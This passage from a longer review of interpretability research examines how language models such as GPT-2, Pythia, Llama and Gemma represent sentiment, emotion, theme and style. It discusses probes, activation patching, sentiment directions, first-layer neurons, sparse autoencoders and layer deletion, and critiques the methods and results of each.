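Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes on the residual stream of instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest model is included here only for comparison. Three datasets contained positive and negative film reviews, and a fourth contained short texts labelled with one of six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise.

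The stream has one vector per token but a probe needs one per text, so Di Palma and colleagues tried the last token's vector and five ways of combining all the tokens' vectors, such as taking the mean. They also tried twelve kinds of classifier. The table gives the best results for the emotions and for one of the review datasets, which comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Model | Reviews, any method | Reviews, last token | Emotions, any method | Emotions, last token |
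|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B (16 layers) | 94.5%, layer 10 | 93.5%, layer 8 | 78.8%, layers 1 and 10 | 68.3%, layer 7 |
| 3B (28 layers) | 95.9%, layer 5 | 95.2%, layer 13 | 82.2%, layer 1 | 69.4%, layer 4 |
| 8B (32 layers) | 96.1%, layer 3 | 95.3%, layer 14 | 86.9%, layer 0 | 68.9%, layer 4 |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers, and emotions in the early ones. The first claim fits the last-token results well. But when the probe could use all the tokens, the best layers in the two larger models were 5 and 3, which are not in the middle.

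These best layers are also not very meaningful. In the 8B model, layer 3 scored 96.05% and layer 14 came second with 95.99%, a difference of one sentence in a test set of 1,821. With so many combinations of layer, classifier and pooling method, small chance differences decide which scores highest.

The emotion results probably come from the probe learning which words go with which emotions. Near the bottom of the network, the mean of all the token vectors is close to a mean of word embeddings, so the probe gets something like a list of the words in the text. With 6,000 training examples, it can learn that *furious* goes with anger and *grateful* with joy, even if no layer has processed emotion. When the probe got only the last token's vector, accuracy in the 8B model fell by 18 percentage points.

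The last token's vector is the most relevant one here because the model predicts the next token from it. Attention usually has to carry sentiment there from earlier words, which would explain why reading sentiment from that vector works best in the middle layers.

Even at that position, information about sentiment may not reach the output. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 1B model for the sentiment of a review, it was right only 72.1% of the time, while a last-token probe reached 93.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on 6,920 labelled examples, while the model was given none. The gap was much smaller for the 8B model, which scored 93.4% against the probe's 95.3%.

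### Patching GPT-2 and reading the result with a probe

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched activations one layer at a time in the 12-layer GPT-2 (layers 0 to 11). The paper used pairs of sentences that differed in a sentiment word or in its context.

Hatua trained a linear sentiment probe on GPT-2's final layer, where it reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples, and measured how much each patch changed the probability that the probe gave to a sentiment, not the probability of the next token. This doesn't show by itself that any layer shifts GPT-2's predictions through sentiment, because a patch could change the probe's output a lot and leave the logits of *great* and *awful* nearly unchanged.

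To test word-level sentiment, Hatua replaced a positive word with a negative one. Patching had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, peaking at layer 0. Across 2,000 pairs, patching at the sentiment word changed the probe's output more than patching at other words, with a mean difference score of 0.147. The effects varied little between contexts in layers 0 to 3 (variability 0.038) and much more in layers 4 to 11 (0.356). Hatua takes this to mean that the early layers detect sentiment words regardless of context.

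To test how context affects sentiment, Hatua used 8,000 text pairs of 14 kinds. Some added a negation, as in *nice* and *not nice*. Others changed the setting, since *haunting* is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%, although Hatua had expected layers 4 to 8 to account for most of it. Negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in layer 11, while the change of setting had its largest effect in layer 2.

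The two parts of this result, early words and late context, may largely follow from the experiment's design. At layer 0, the two sentences of a word pair differ almost only at the changed word, so copying the residual stream at that position carries over nearly the whole difference. In higher layers, attention has spread some of the difference to other positions, which the same patch doesn't copy. The effect would then peak at layer 0 even if later layers did all the substantive processing of sentiment.

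The probe reads the final layer, layer 11. If the patch at that layer covers the vector the probe reads, the probe receives the other sentence's vector instead. The reported totals, which rise from 829 at layer 0 to 5,537 at layer 11, fit this explanation. If these are sums over the 8,000 pairs, the average patch changed the probe's probability by 0.10 at layer 0 and by 0.69 at layer 11.

The context pairs give another reason for doubt. One of the 14 kinds just swaps strong sentiment words, such as *incredible* and *abysmal*, and it too had its largest effect in layer 11, so the same sort of swap counts as early in one test and late in the other. The paper also reports that seven kinds peaked in layers 0 to 2, but that 13 of 15 had layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. Both can be true only if it ranked the layers in two different ways.

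### A direction for sentiment

Earlier studies had already measured the model's own output. The idea that a network might store sentiment in a simple form goes back to 2017, when Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a model that generated reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction in the residual stream that tracked sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The dot product of the stream with such a direction should be high for positive text and low for negative text.

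They started with short artificial reviews: "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. From the stream at the adjective, they derived a direction in five ways:

- Mean difference subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the cluster centres.
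- PCA takes the direction of greatest variation, also without labels.
- Logistic regression trains a probe and uses its weights.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction itself, so that patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

In GPT-2 Small's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. To test the directions on ordinary web text, Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of values along each direction as positive, negative or neutral. The labels agreed with the direction for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method, though people checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily.

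The model's embeddings already separated positive adjectives from negative ones before any layer had run. Chihaia and colleagues conclude from their much smaller model that sentiment has to form gradually, which this result makes less likely. GPT-2's layers can add context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words *fail* and *doubt* start out negative and become positive within a few layers. Across 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of the values changed sign between layers 1 and 10.

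Some feed-forward neurons seem to help process negation. Tigges and colleagues looked for neurons in GPT-2 Small whose value vectors point strongly along the sentiment direction. One in layer 3 is active on *hesitate* after a negation, as in "would not hesitate", one in layer 5 on negative words after *didn't* or *doesn't*, and one in layer 6 on *but* after *not bad*. So the model partly processes negation in layers 3 to 6, well before the late layers where Hatua's patches had their largest effects. The two findings are compatible if negation first changes the sentiment value at the word itself and attention later moves the result to the end of the sentence.

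The direction also gave sensible values on a French text in the middle layers of Pythia-2.8B, even though the adjectives used to find it were all English. This suggests that it does more than record which English words were in the list. However, the evidence is a colour-coded passage from *Harry Potter*, without a measured score.

### Patching a single direction

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched only the part of an activation that lies along it. With a for the activation in the current run, a′ for the one from the opposite review and d for the direction, scaled to length 1,

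patched activation = a + ((a′ − a) · d) d

The patch leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. The table shows two results for Pythia-1.4B at the best layer for each method: the difference between the logits of a positive and a negative answer, and how often the patch reversed which was higher. The Treebank columns use real film reviews, followed by "Review Sentiment:", with *Positive* and *Negative* as the answers.

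| Direction | Artificial reviews, shift | Artificial reviews, reversed | Treebank, shift | Treebank, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

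A random direction has almost no effect, so the model clearly depends on something along these particular directions. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. The Treebank results are also a fair test of generalisation, because the directions came from the artificial reviews, but they exclude the 17% of examples that the model already got wrong.

The directions found by DAS and the other methods have high cosine similarity, but on real reviews DAS reversed the answer in 53.5% of cases and the others in at most 17.4%. This may be because the direction that best separates positive from negative adjectives only approximates the one that later layers use. But DAS is trained to change logits, so it could also find a direction that works partly by pushing the model into states that don't occur in normal text. Tigges and colleagues mention this risk and kept the simpler methods as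 a check. Giving DAS two or three dimensions instead of one reduced the shift on real reviews to 42.8% and 35.9%, respectively.

Patching had its strongest effect on real reviews at layers near the middle of the model. One would expect the first layer to work best if the direction merely reflected the input words, or the last layer if it merely pointed towards the output words.

Tigges and colleagues also added multiples of the sentiment direction to the residual stream while GPT-2 Small continued a positive review that ended "I thought the movie was just very". As the multiples became more negative, the continuations gradually became negative and stayed mostly coherent.

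### Which words went up

Most measures in these experiments are differences between two tokens: *good* and *bad*, *Positive* and *Negative*, *excited* and *nervous*. As in the four-word example, a large shift in this difference shows that the direction affects the choice between the two answers, but not that positive words rose together.

For the artificial reviews, Tigges and colleagues used sets of common positive and negative completions, such as *great* and *terrible*. This is better, but an average over a set has the same weakness.

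Some indirect evidence supports a category-level effect. In Pythia-1.4B, the same DAS direction moved the model's predictions from words like *great* to words like *terrible* in the artificial reviews, and from *Positive* to *Negative* after real ones. A direction tied to a single answer token would not do that. The steered continuations also suggest a category-level effect, but only the first word tests it without interference, because each later word also depends on the negative words already written.

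But a direction can affect many different answers without directly raising the logits of many words. Later layers may use it to pick whichever token fits the prompt, such as *terrible* in one format and *Negative* in another. The direction would then carry information about a category, but the change in the prediction could still be concentrated on one token. To test this, one could repeat the patch, record the logits of 50 positive and 50 negative words not used to find the direction, and calculate how much of the change lies between the two groups rather than within them.

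Tigges and colleagues also found a second direction, v, which separates emotionally charged words from neutral ones. If y is the sentiment direction, positive sentiment is v + y and negative sentiment is v − y. A layer that adds v strengthens both positive and negative sentiment, while one that adds y moves the state from negative to positive. One can therefore describe the same activations with one two-sided sentiment direction or with separate directions for positive and negative, and experiments on y alone can't distinguish between these descriptions.

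### From the adjective to the answer in GPT-2 Small

To see which layers turn sentiment into a prediction, Tigges and colleagues traced the effect of individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the artificial reviews. They identified nine heads that do most of the work. With layers numbered from 0, the process has two routes:

1. Heads in layers 9, 10 and 11 attend from the end of the prompt directly to the adjective and the verb, and add what they find to the final position.
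2. Heads in layers 6 and 7 first copy sentiment from those words to the second occurrence of *movie*. Heads in layers 8 and 9 then read it from there and add it to the final position.

The second route is surprising because *movie* has no sentiment of its own and the original words remain available. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation. Its effect was fairly small in GPT-2 Small, where interfering with the path from the two main heads in layer 7 changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%.

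They then patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb. Patching all directions shifted the logit difference by 75% and reversed the answer in 97% of cases. Patching only the sentiment direction shifted it by 54.8% and reversed the answer in 58.3% of cases. This one direction therefore accounts for almost three quarters of the shift, but the other directions also matter, since the answer often stays the same when they aren't patched.

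The circuit also suggests a more modest interpretation of Hatua's findings about late layers. Sentiment reaches the final position mainly through heads in layers 8 to 11, so patching those layers would have the largest effect on anything measured at the end of the sentence, whether the sentiment came from a single word or from a complicated context.

These heads are close enough to the output that direct logit attribution would show whether they raise the logits of *great*, *excellent* and *wonderful* by similar amounts. The circuit analysis instead scored each head by its effect on the logit difference, so it shows that layers 8 to 11 favour positive answers over negative ones, but not how widely the change is spread across words.

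### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Summarisation was more important in Pythia-2.8B. Tigges and colleagues gave it stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with one of their names followed by "feels very". They measured the logit of *excited* minus that of *nervous*. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model they tried that could do this task.

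Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "hates parties" rather than to the words themselves. To test whether the comma really carried the information, the researchers fixed the attention weights, so that the model couldn't just look elsewhere, and patched different positions:

| What they patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, with commas | −75% |
| Phrase only, commas unchanged | −38% |
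| Commas only | −37% |

The commas alone thus carried about as much usable information as all the words before them. The punctuation's share grew with distance from the answer. When the phrases ended in full stops and the answer followed directly, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15.

The same thing happens in real reviews. Tigges and colleagues took Treebank examples with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of that advantage. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

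Tigges and colleagues conclude from these figures that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect passes through commas. Their logit differences suggest about a quarter, since removing the direction everywhere reduced them by 71% and removing it only at commas reduced them by 18%. Accuracy exaggerates the effect if many examples were near the borderline.

Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector reduced the logit difference by 17% and accuracy by 19%, about the same as removing the one direction. The other information in the comma vectors seems to matter little for this task. Running the same test on other neutral tokens, such as *the*, would show whether commas are special or whether any token after a sentiment word picks up some of its sentiment.

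It isn't clear that other models use punctuation in this way. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, examined GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. They used logic puzzles instead of sentiment ("Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?") and fine-tuned each model to answer *True*, *False* or *Unknown*. In one test they set the activations for the full stops and the question mark to zero at a single layer, and in another they did the same to all the remaining tokens instead.

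In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, these punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient, meaning the model failed without them and could still answer with nothing else. This held for one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The question mark comes at the end of the question, where GPT-2 has to form its answer, so its importance in the late layers may have little to do with punctuation. The full stops are better evidence of punctuation's role, and they were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

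Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the activations at a full stop between two prompts and asked the model about the other prompt's content. In GPT-2 this worked best at layer 4, so the full stop carries some information about its sentence. The study makes it risky to assume that what holds for Pythia's commas holds for newer models, though it isn't a replication of the comma result because it involved fine-tuning and a different task.

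### Sentiment and tone in newer models

The sentiment direction itself has held up better. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 221 invented events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative version of each event in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for each of four audiences, such as specialists and children, for a total of 3,536 texts. Du and colleagues subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive text's vector in each pair, then averaged these differences over the training events to get the shared direction.

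On new events, the average differences for tones and for audiences were both closely aligned with the shared direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. For individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The averages align more closely because whatever is peculiar to one event or wording cancels out over many pairs.

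The large remainder isn't in itself evidence that sentiment needs more than one direction. A positive and a negative sentence about the same event differ in many words, and all of those differences end up in the remainder. For a single direction in a residual stream thousands of numbers wide, 17% to 30% is a large share.

Part of the remainder depended on how the text was written. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues predicted the tone and audience of new pairs from their differences. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 points for audience. So the change from negative to positive looks somewhat different in a formal text than in a casual one.

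They also report that two directions capture 90% to 95% of the variation among the averages for the four tones or the four audiences. This is less compact than it sounds, because four averages can vary in at most three dimensions, and two directions would capture 67% of the variation even if it were spread evenly across all three.

Du and colleagues added the tone part of the remainder to Llama's stream during generation. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the altered texts for the intended tone 92.8% of the time, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment, so tone can change without changing sentiment. But judgements of whole texts can't show how the next-token logits moved. A formal tone could come from a general rise in formal vocabulary or from a few early words, such as *regarding*, that set the style for the rest.

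Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, one by Choi and Weber and one by Sun and colleagues, that map emotions in language models, along with valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Sun and colleagues also used interventions to control these properties in the output. Emotions allow a more precise test of category-level shifts than positive and negative sentiment do. For example, *furious* and *miserable* are both negative, but a direction for anger should raise *furious* and *outraged* together, but not *miserable*.

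## Theme and style: features that depend on the wider context

Sentiment can depend on one or two words, but the theme or style of a passage usually depends on many. The word *telescope* could come from an astronomy article, a shop catalogue or a spy novel. If *Jupiter*, *galaxies* and *wavelength* occur nearby, the astronomy article is much more likely. A layer could detect the theme without relying on any particular word, because an attention head that spreads its weights over many earlier tokens outputs roughly a weighted average of their contents, and a feed-forward neuron can respond to that average.

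In an invented example, an attention head weights 100 tokens equally. Before weighting, each astronomy word contributes 8 to a neuron's input, and every other word contributes 0. One astronomy word therefore adds 0.08 to the input, while 15 add 1.2. The neuron reacts strongly to a passage full of astronomy words but barely to a single mention of Jupiter.

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) argues that many neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small get input in this way, and works out which words each responds to.

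### Averaging in GPT-2 Small's first layer

Real attention weights depend on both where a token is and what it is, so Gibson first separated the two. A head gives each token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. If a score is the sum of a position part and a content part, the exponential in the softmax turns the sum into a product:

weight of token i = p(i) · c(i) / D, where D = p(1)·c(1) + … + p(n)·c(n)

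Here p(i) is the weight position i would get if all tokens were identical, so the values of p add up to 1. The factor c(i) depends on the token at position i.

In GPT-2, attention scores don't split exactly into token and position parts, because the model adds the token and position vectors and then normalises the sum, using a divisor that depends on both. Gibson used estimates of the divisor that allow the split. Across 100 web texts, the resulting weights typically put about 5% of a head's attention on the wrong tokens.

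Some of the layer's 12 heads focus on nearby tokens, some weight all positions about equally, and others give slowly decreasing weight to more distant tokens. Gibson used six of the last group.

The remaining obstacle is D, which changes with the text and makes every token's weight depend on all the others. But D is itself a weighted average of the values of c, and an average over many tokens varies little. If the tokens were independent random draws, the standard deviation of D would be that of c multiplied by

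√( p(1)² + p(2)² + … + p(n)² )

This factor is 0.1 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and 0.5 for one that spreads it evenly over four. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so Gibson also calculated D for 1,000 web texts and found it moderately stable for the six heads. It varied most in the three heads whose scores depend on very common words such as *the*, and computer code gave unusual values in two of those three.

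Gibson then treated D as a constant for each head, taking its value from a single "calibration text" with an average share of common words. The current token was always *the*, in the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window, and one set of position weights served all six heads. With all this fixed, each word in the text adds an amount to a neuron's input that doesn't depend on the other words:

input from context ≈ p(1)·k(w₁) + p(2)·k(w₂) + … + p(n)·k(wₙ)

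For each neuron, k(w) is a fixed number for every token w in the vocabulary. Gibson compares this to naive Bayes classification, a simple way of sorting texts that adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. Such a sum suits themes well but would be much less useful for negation. The negation neurons that Tigges and colleagues found in the same model are in layers 3 to 6.

### Neurons for topics, registers and British English

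To find context-sensitive neurons, Gibson kept those with at least 20 tokens whose k had a magnitude above 5. Hundreds of the layer's 3,072 neurons met this criterion. Because it excludes neurons that respond to only a few words, the result shows that the layer has many broad detectors, but not that they outnumber narrow ones.

Most of the selected neurons correspond to topics. One has high values for *Jupiter*, *telescope* and *galaxies*, and others cover American football, medical research, cryptocurrency and restaurants. Some correspond more closely to style. One neuron's top tokens include *pursuant*, *hereby* and *notwithstanding*, another's include *hath*, *morrow* and *seldom*, and a third's include *Yeah*, *Honestly* and *Basically*.

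The published list makes the layer look somewhat tidier than it is. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek-R1 name each neuron's topic from its top 50 tokens, and told it to leave out neurons dominated by odd word fragments and to allow a few tokens that didn't fit. Gibson also left out several neurons that seemed to encode social stereotypes.

The main example is neuron 704, which distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include *favour*, *centre*, *colour*, *BBC*, *Scotland* and *NHS*. Those that lower it most include *favor*, *center*, *color*, *Texas*, *attorney* and *baseball*. The fragments *recogn* and *emphas* are also near the top, while *recognize* and *realize* are near the bottom, probably because the tokenizer has a single token for *recognize* but splits the rarer *recognise*.

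The neuron thus responds to both spelling and subject matter, and an American article about Scotland would match only one of the two. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson's method can find a neuron without running the model on text that activates it.

To test the approximation, Gibson ran GPT-2 on 1,000 other web texts, put *the* at the position under study and recorded what the six heads added to each neuron's input. For the median neuron, the predicted and actual amounts had a correlation of 0.95, but the prediction left 14% of the variance unexplained. With that correlation, only about 10% would be unexplained if the predictions had the right scale and average, so some of the error is probably systematic. Gibson reports small biases of this kind and has no explanation for them. The approximation also consistently underestimated the input to a neuron associated with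 religious texts when the text was the Bible, which has an unusual share of common words.

This is good accuracy for a formula that ignores almost everything about word order, but it applies only to the input from the six heads. The neuron also gets input from the other heads and from the current token, which was always *the* in these tests. A neuron could therefore get strong evidence of British English from the context and still be inactive on most words of a British text.

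### From detecting a theme to predicting its words

Gibson measured only the input to neuron 704, but the neuron's effect on the prediction depends on its value vector. The neuron might raise the logits of British words or of other tokens common in British texts, such as single quotation marks. It might instead provide information that only later layers use.

A first-layer neuron for astronomy may not directly promote astronomy words, since that could happen in any of the 11 later layers. In WikiLM, the top tokens of lower-layer value vectors also almost never matched the next word.

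If neuron 704 does raise British spellings, it would also complicate the distinction between category-level and token-level shifts. In another invented example, an update changes the logits of *colour*, *flavour*, *color* and *flavor* by +1, +1, −1 and −1. If we group the words by spelling, all of the variation lies between the groups. If we group them by meaning, with *colour* and *color* in one group and *flavour* and *flavor* in the other, both groups have an average change of 0 and all of the variation lies within them. The update favours *colour* over a word with the same meaning, as a token-level shift would, but it could do the same for hundreds of other pairs at once.

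A test that groups words only by meaning would therefore miss a shift in style, even one that affected many words. A better test for neuron 704 would be to mean-ablate it on British text and measure how the logits of many spelling pairs change. Adding pairs such as *lorry* and *truck* would show whether the effect extends beyond spelling.

### Sparse autoencoders and the nouns in Gemma-3-4B

Neurons aren't the only units in which researchers look for themes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained to rebuild an activation vector as the sum of a few vectors chosen from a large learned set. With x for the activation,

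x ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is fixed after training, and each strength f depends on the text. Most strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers call a direction and its strength a feature. The formula resembles the sum of value vectors in a feed-forward layer, but the features are part of the autoencoder and only approximate what the model represents.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used this method on Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Their paper, *The Grounding Gap*, mainly compares how people and language models describe abstract concepts such as *justice*, and they treat the feature analysis as exploratory. The analysis is relevant here because they counted features just before the model had to produce a particular noun.

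Chlapanis and colleagues chose 426 nouns: 110 for things that people perceive or do with the body, 102 for emotions and other internal states, 102 for social matters and 112 abstract ones. For each noun, a larger model wrote ten sentences that worked like easy riddles and ended in that noun. One sentence for *surprise* describes friends who seem to have forgotten a birthday, then jump out of the dark, having planned a … The researchers removed the final noun, ran Gemma on the rest and recorded the features at the last remaining token.

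For each noun, they took a feature's median strength across the sentences, which is above zero only if the feature was active in at least half of those sentences. They then made two counts at every layer. The broad count included every feature with a median above zero for at least one noun. The category count included only features with a median above zero for at least five nouns from the same category.

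The broad count was about 1,500 at layer 17, rose to about 3,500 by layer 24 and then stayed level. The category count rose slightly after layer 15, stayed level through most of the remaining layers and jumped in the last one. Chlapanis and colleagues think that the model starts to select the next word from layer 17 onwards. They hypothesise that the category features are mostly involved in determining the theme and context of the text so far, not in choosing a specific word.

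This would fit other evidence that the identity of the next token emerges late, but the counts could have other explanations. The ten riddles for *surprise* probably share clues such as birthdays and hiding. A feature for parties would then be active in most of them and would be included in the broad count even if it were unrelated to the word *surprise*. The rise after layer 17 could partly come from attention moving such clues to the last position.

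The category count has a similar problem. Every sentence stops just before a noun, so a feature that means "a noun comes next" would be active for at least five nouns in all four categories. The instructions for the riddles also named a theme for every category except the abstract one, so a feature could respond to the wording of the riddles rather than to the kind of noun that follows. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the category count jumps in the last layer, where the choice of a specific word should matter most.

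Multiplying each feature's direction by the unembedding would help by showing which words' logits the feature raises. A feature that raises the logits of *surprise*, *shock* and other words for sudden events would be category-level even if it was active for only one noun on the list.

### Features for food, family and emotion

Chlapanis and colleagues also checked whether the category features match human judgements. They used 751 nouns that people had rated on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to emotion or sound. They prompted Gemma for properties of each noun and correlated each feature's strength at the end of the prompt with the ratings.

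The best features reached correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 on most scales. Picking the best of thousands of features inflates these correlations, but with 751 nouns, chance alone would rarely produce one above 0.2. So Gemma seems to have features that match these human categories. However, these features respond to a noun already in the prompt, which is easier than predicting one.

Some features are narrower than the human category or divide it differently. In the layers that a public feature-browsing website covers, the best match for sensory words responds mainly to food, and the best match for social words responds mainly to family relations. The best match for internal states covers both positive and negative emotions. If it raises the probability of the words it responds to, it would make both *joy* and *anger* more likely without changing the sentiment.

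To see whether the features affect what Gemma writes, the researchers fixed one feature at a time at a high strength while Gemma listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the associations into categories. Fixing the social feature increased social associations by 14.7%, and fixing the internal-state feature increased associations with internal states by 9.4%. The sensory feature increased associations with the senses by 5.3%, and the motor feature increased associations with the body by 4.7%.

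These increases show that the features can move the output towards a theme. But like the summed probabilities in the four-word example, the shares don't show whether a whole category became more likely or just a few words such as *friends*. Chlapanis and colleagues consider the experiment only a sanity check, because the features' artificially high strength overrides the model's normal state.

### Text types in GPT-2 Small

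*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, provides weaker evidence on style. It applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to four layers of GPT-2 Small and compared the results with the larger Gemma 2 9B. The texts expressed the same content in different forms. They included greetings in three languages, statements in formal and plain English, and a subtraction written as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

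For each form, the post identified the features that were most selective for it. Two forms of the same content shared few of these features. Their average overlap in GPT-2 was 0.15, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and two sets of five features with one in common score 0.11. When the post instead compared the strengths of all features, texts on the same topic were much more alike (average cosine similarity of about 0.5) than texts on different topics (about 0.14).

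The post concludes that the most selective features detect surface form, while the whole pattern reflects meaning. The low overlap supports the claim about surface form. The evidence for meaning is weaker, because "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" share most of their words as well as their meaning, and some of the topics, such as Python code and formal English, are text types. A comparison with texts that share words but not a topic would be more informative.

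The post also set the selective features to zero and counted how often GPT-2's answer changed. The German feature at layer 10 had the largest effect, changing the answer on 7 of 12 prompts. This suggests that the feature matters for some predictions.

For formal English, almost no answers changed at any layer. This is weak evidence about whether the feature promotes formal vocabulary, because many of the prompts asked for facts, such as George Washington's birth year, whose answers are the same in any register.

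## Deleting and swapping layers

Setting a single feature to zero removes only a small part of what a layer adds. A cruder experiment removes the whole layer and measures how much the prediction changes. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this for every layer of eight models and also swapped neighbouring layers. They then proposed that language models work in four stages. In their account, the middle layers build a representation of the text's meaning without bringing the prediction much closer to the next token, and the last layers turn that representation into a specific token.

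### How much of the prediction survives

The eight models were the four sizes of GPT-2, from the 12-layer Small to the 48-layer XL, and four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For other measurements, Lad and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi models and, in a later revision, small Qwen and Llama models. The test text was one million tokens from the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train Pythia.

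Write F(x) for the update that one layer computes from the stream x, and G for the next layer's update. The stream after both layers is then

normal: x + F(x) + G(x + F(x))

first layer deleted: x + G(x)

layers swapped: x + G(x) + F(x + G(x))

Swapping two layers keeps both of their updates but gives each layer a different input. If neither layer's update depended on the other's, the swap would not change the model's output.

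Without retraining, models with deleted or swapped layers kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy. That range must describe layers away from the ends, because deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic. The model then spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than deletions, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers matters little there.

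Models with more layers were more robust. This isn't surprising, since one layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 Small's stack but only a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL's. Depth may also explain why GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, whose 1.4-billion-parameter model has only 24 layers. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout contributed too, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 with this method, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

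One of their main measures was the share of positions where the top token stayed the same. Like the settling layer, it counts a switch to a near-synonym the same as a switch to an unrelated word. Recording the new top tokens would show whether the layer had supplied the general meaning or only the choice of word.

### Detokenization

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization, in which the model joins the pieces of a word or name into one unit. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that respond to *Libertarian* when the tokenizer has split it into *Libert* and *arian*.

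The attention heads give some support for this. Heads in early layers put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do. One early head in Pythia-2.8B carries information from the first tokens of a four-token word to its last token, but does not do so on comparison texts.

The damage from deleting the first layer is weaker evidence. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer side by side, so its first feed-forward part receives only the current token and can't join it with others. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Removing it would harm every later layer even if the joining happened elsewhere.

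Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the stage more directly in 12 models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They split words that the tokenizer stores whole. They counted a word as rejoined if, near the top of the network, the stream at its last piece pointed in nearly the same direction as the stream for the intact word. By this measure, the model rejoined *po* + *or* (cosine similarity 0.91) but not *err* + *or* (0.48).

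Since both splits end in *or*, any difference at that position must come through attention. Copying the attention output of Llama 2's second layer from a successful run into a failed one closed 53% of the gap on average. When the two words shared their first piece, as *folder* and *food* do, the same patch closed only 1%, while patching the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current one.

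Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all 12 models, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. It took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode position by rotating vectors, and 5 to 10 in models that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position. These results support an early joining stage, but they don't place it in the layer whose deletion does the most damage. In Llama 2, patching the first layer had no effect. The study also excluded words that have no single-token form, for which the stage presumably matters most.

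### Meaning without a prediction

In the second stage, feature engineering, the model is supposed to work out properties of the text that later layers can use. This stage is an attempt to explain two measurements that seem to conflict.

In this part of the network, logit-lens predictions stay far from the final prediction in KL divergence and keep probability spread over many tokens, but probes improve. Lad and colleagues used a word-in-context task, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In all the model families they tested, probe accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. They also cite intervention studies, including one by Tigges and colleagues in which patching the sentiment direction on real reviews worked best near the middle of the model.

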